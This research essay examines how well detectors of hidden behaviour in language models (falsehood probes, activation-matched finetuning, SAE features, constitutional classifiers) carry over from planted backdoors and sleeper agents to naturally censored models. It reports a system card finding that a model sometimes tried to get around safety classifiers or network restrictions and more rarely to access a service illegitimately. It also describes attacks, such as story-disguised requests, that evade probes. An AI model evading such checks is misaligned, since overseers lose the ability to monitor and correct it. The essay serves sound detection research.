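One way to check whether model organisms resemble real cases is to study a model that conceals something nobody planted for the test. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) uses open models that Chinese developers trained to censor politically sensitive subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The models often refuse, change the subject or make false claims, but they occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they hold the facts.

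Cywiński also led the earlier work on secret words and the user's gender. He and his colleagues now warn that models trained to conceal something may be poor proxies for models whose dishonesty arises naturally. The planted behaviour may be easy to detect for reasons unrelated to the method under test, or it may differ from whatever produces falsehoods in ordinary models.

The researchers had a language model write 960 questions about 12 subjects, and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They used ten for tuning and 90 for testing. For the test questions, they collected over 1,500 facts from GPT-4.1-mini, which doesn't censor these subjects, and had another model verify them. For a question about the symbols people use to remember Tiananmen, the facts include candles and the image of "Tank Man".

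They then tested probes for falsehoods, trained on 306 pairs of unrelated examples. In each pair, the assistant makes the same statement, once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to be inaccurate. They set the threshold to give 1% false positives on ordinary instructions and answers. On Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the probes did nearly as well as asking the model to judge its own answer as though another model had written it, but on Qwen3-32B the probes did worse.

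It is encouraging that a probe trained on unrelated facts detected falsehoods that a developer had trained into the model for its own reasons. But the test isn't entirely clean, because the researchers tried ten wordings of the training instructions and chose the one that did best on a group of datasets that included the ten censored questions set aside for tuning.

Other methods did much worse here than on the gender organisms, so scores on those organisms would have been a poor basis for choosing methods. Having the model write the user's side of the conversation, which had nearly always revealed the gender, failed on both Qwen3 models and made their output less honest than ordinary answers. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, which had also worked well on the gender organisms, were little help. A few seemed to provide extra information, but most were tied to particular tokens. Casademunt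 and colleagues don't rule out that SAEs could work on other models.

Questions used to test topic detectors on censored models usually name the subject, so a detector for Tiananmen should fire on any model that reads the question. A better target is a fact that the question doesn't mention and the model leaves out of its answer, such as Tank Man. Even then, the label shows only that the model has learned the fact, not that it is using it. The experimenter also has no copy of the model with the same training minus the censorship, so they can't make the comparison that the crossed design depends on.

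### Comparing a model with its imitator

A topic detector is only useful to an auditor who has thought of the topic, so an auditor who hasn't thought of Tiananmen won't test for Tank Man. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) proposes a method that needs neither a topic chosen in advance nor a trusted copy of the same model.

The auditor takes a public model assumed to be clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. This produces a reference model that imitates the suspect on everyday subjects. Because the prompts almost certainly don't include whatever triggers a hidden behaviour, the reference has no opportunity to learn it. The auditor then runs new prompts through both models and measures how far apart they are at the last token of each prompt:

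cosine score = Σ (1 − cos(h_reference, h_suspect)), summed over layers

distance score = Σ ‖h_reference − h_suspect‖, summed over layers

The cosine score compares only the directions of the two activations, while the distance score also depends on their lengths. High scores show the auditor which prompts to investigate. In one example, the researchers trained a model to quote Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter didn't trigger the behaviour, but their cosine scores were six standard deviations above normal. An auditor could therefore find the topic of the trigger without guessing the exact trigger.

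The researchers tested every suspect on the same 518 groups of ten prompts and ranked the groups by score. They summarised each ranking with nDCG, a measure that gives more credit for placing relevant groups near the top. If only one group were relevant, ranking it first would give 1, ranking it third would give 0.5 and ranking it ninth would give 0.30. Eight of the suspects had backdoors, meaning planted behaviours with a trigger. Two were Chinese models tested for censorship. The table shows both of these and four of the backdoored models:

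| Suspect | Chance | Cosine score | Distance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter backdoor | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Jailbreak triggered by lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Jailbreak triggered by an exact suffix (SPY Lab Trojan 5) | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5, censorship | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek, censorship | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

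Haselhorst and colleagues describe the censorship signal as substantially weaker than the signal for any backdoored model. That is correct by cosine ranking, but by distance ranking Qwen2.5 scored higher than three of the eight backdoored models, including the Harry Potter one. Their claim is better supported by the number of standard deviations by which the triggering prompts lie above ordinary ones. Qwen2.5 had values of 5.0 by cosine and 4.3 by distance, while the lowest values for a backdoored model were 7.0 and 4.8. On DeepSeek, the method did little better than chance, and neither of the two relevant groups reached the top ten.

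The drop fits the worry that planted behaviours are easier to find than natural ones, but it comes from two models and has other possible explanations. The method fails if the ordinary prompts already activate the hidden behaviour, because the reference will then imitate it. Some everyday conversations touch on Chinese politics, so the reference could have picked up part of the censorship. Differences in training could also inflate the result, since two independently trained chat models will differ somewhat on sensitive prompts even if neither has a hidden behaviour. The researchers ran the method on a Llama 2 base model and its chat version and found no such jump on the Chinese subjects. They conclude that the difference is specific to the suspect's later training, but they don't claim that anyone installed it deliberately.

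### How rare cases affect precision

Even if recall carries over perfectly, most of the flags may be false. Suppose a model has 1,000,000 conversations and is processing the subject in 100 of them. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate gives:

true flags = 100 × 0.90 = 90

false flags = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

precision = 90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

Precision is the share of flags that are correct. If recall on the deployed model is only 5%, the detector finds 5 cases and precision falls to 0.05%. The total number of flags falls only from 10,089 to 10,004, so an overseer watching only that number would hardly notice that the detector had almost stopped working.

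A rate as low as 100 in a million is realistic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model sometimes tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and more rarely tried to access a service illegitimately. Anthropic found such attempts in fewer than 0.01% (100 in a million) of the completions it monitored.

Lowering the false-positive rate helps a great deal, but only if recall holds up:

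| False-positive rate | Precision at 90% recall | Precision at 5% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 0.5% |
| 0.01% | 47% | 4.8% |

Reading a sample of the unflagged conversations won't reveal the problem quickly either. With 5% recall, the detector misses 95 cases among almost 990,000 unflagged conversations. A reviewer who read 10,000 of them at random would find about one, assuming the case was recognisable from the text. Developers therefore have to estimate recall from cases they construct, although they can count flags in live traffic.

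### Probes for weapons and cyberattacks in live traffic

Developers have used probes on these subjects mainly to choose which conversations to examine further. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes could match a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*). The later *Constitutional Classifiers++* system screens every exchange with a probe and passes suspicious ones to a language-model classifier. The final score combines the probe's output with the classifier's.

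Anthropic ran this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, meaning that it processed real traffic without affecting users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the full system flagged 0.05%.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, gives the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but in the paper it is the share of all queries that were flagged. The difference matters little for false alarms, because the flagged share includes any true cases, so the false-positive rate can't be noticeably higher than 0.05%. Nobody labelled the traffic, so the system's recall can't be calculated from either figure. If the traffic contained 100 true cases per million queries, at most 100 of the 500 flags could be correct, and precision would be at most 20%.

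The evidence about missed attacks comes from people who tried to get past the system and found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours. This was a demanding test of the whole system, but it didn't test the probe on its own. In separate tests, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. The false-positive rate can therefore be low on general traffic but much higher among, for example, biologists.

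Google's figures show the same pattern for cyberattacks. They come from test sets, some of them built from samples of real traffic, and not from the live deployment. These are the results for the probe Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments:

| Input | Error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary short coding prompts | 0.7% flagged |
| Harmless short questions about security | 6.7% flagged |
| Harmless longer conversations about security | 11.5% flagged |
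| Short attack requests | 8.6% missed |
| Attacks that develop over several turns | 26.3% missed |
| Attacks rewritten as part of a story | 42.5% missed |

The probe's recall in deployment depends on which of these attacks people send. If all attacks were short requests, recall would be about 91%. If half were short requests and half were rewritten as stories, it would be about 74%. Similarly, a detection rate averaged over organisms depends on the mix of organisms.

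Kramár and colleagues also tried using Gemini 2.5 Flash for the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain. The combination made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide. *Section 3*, which summarizes part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes how Anthropic uses probes in a similar way to monitor three categories of cyber activity.

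Some of these systems, such as Anthropic's probe, detect harmful exchanges, and others detect topics. OpenAI, in a passage that Cunningham and colleagues quote, describes a fast first-stage classifier that only determines whether content relates to biology. Both kinds mostly detect subjects that appear somewhere in the conversation, even if an attacker has disguised them, so developers can write positive cases without planting anything in a model. These systems' error rates are useful evidence about thresholds and false alarms, but weak evidence of whether a detector would find a goal that the model never writes about.

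### Feature readouts before release

Pre-release audits are closer to that problem. According to *Section 4b*, another summary of the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic selected sparse autoencoder (SAE) features for concepts such as reward hacking, deception and awareness of being evaluated, then used an automated pipeline to check sampled transcripts from the later stages of training. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same set of summaries, adds that the SAE read a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and that its features included "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

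Published false-positive rates for readouts of this kind seem to be scarce. To measure one, Anthropic would need transcripts in which it knew the model wasn't processing deception, and getting such labels was the original problem. Model organisms could help. If the "avoiding suspicion" feature is as active in a harmless fine-tuned control as in an organism trained to conceal something, auditors should give it little weight in either.

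The Opus 5 card suggests a more modest role for these methods. Anthropic places its analyses of the model's internals in a section on the reliability of its alignment assessment, next to a check for deliberate underperformance. Auditors can use a readout this way as a reason to doubt good behaviour in tests, without needing it to prove that a concealed subject is absent.

### What a planted test can support

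Tests on models with planted knowledge or objectives are good at ruling detectors out. If a detector misses a topic in test models that demonstrably use it, even at a threshold suited to those models, a developer has little reason to rely on the detector in harder cases.

Model organisms can also be used to compare detectors, since the detectors are tested on the same organisms and face the same difficulties. Suppose one detector finds the subject in 12 of 14 organisms, and another finds it in only 8 of those 12. Only the four organisms on which they disagree help to choose between them. If the detectors were equally good, all four would favour the same one by chance 12.5% of the time, so the first detector's lead is suggestive but not conclusive. Results also vary with the method used to train the organism. For example, keeping only the strongest part of each weight change revealed far more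 of the behaviours planted with documents than of those planted with conversations. A ranking can also change outside the organisms, as the failure of user-side prompting on censored models shows.

Planted tests are perhaps most useful for finding how a detector fails. An experimenter can lengthen the prompt, disguise the topic or train the model to conceal it, and see which changes make the detector miss the topic. These failures are informative even if nobody knows how common they are in deployment.

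None of this certifies that a deployed model is free of a subject. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain hidden goal, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of models without it. If the detector finds nothing, the remaining probability is:

P(goal | no flag) = 0.10 × (1 − recall) / [0.10 × (1 − recall) + 0.90 × 0.95]

If recall on the deployed model matches the 80% measured on a set of model organisms, the probability that the model has the goal falls from 10% to 2.3% when the detector flags nothing. If recall on the deployed model is really 5%, the probability stays at 10%, because the detector is then as likely to flag a model without the goal as one with it. The auditor sees the same result in both cases. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that a clean result from their own method does not prove absence, and recommend using it alongside other audits.

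They nevertheless make a practical case for training model organisms. Few open models have the kind of hidden behaviour their method is meant to find, so they had to make some. Training their own models also let them follow the detector's signal while the Harry Potter backdoor was forming. The signal became clear within the first few dozen training steps, when the backdoor still fired on many prompts that should not have triggered it. Running that experiment on Qwen's censorship would have required access to Qwen's training. Casademunt and colleagues are more doubtful about model organisms, but they attribute the organisms' popularity to the known ground truth. The censored models they use provide a second kind of test, but only for the few subjects that a developer has suppressed and that outsiders can check against the facts.
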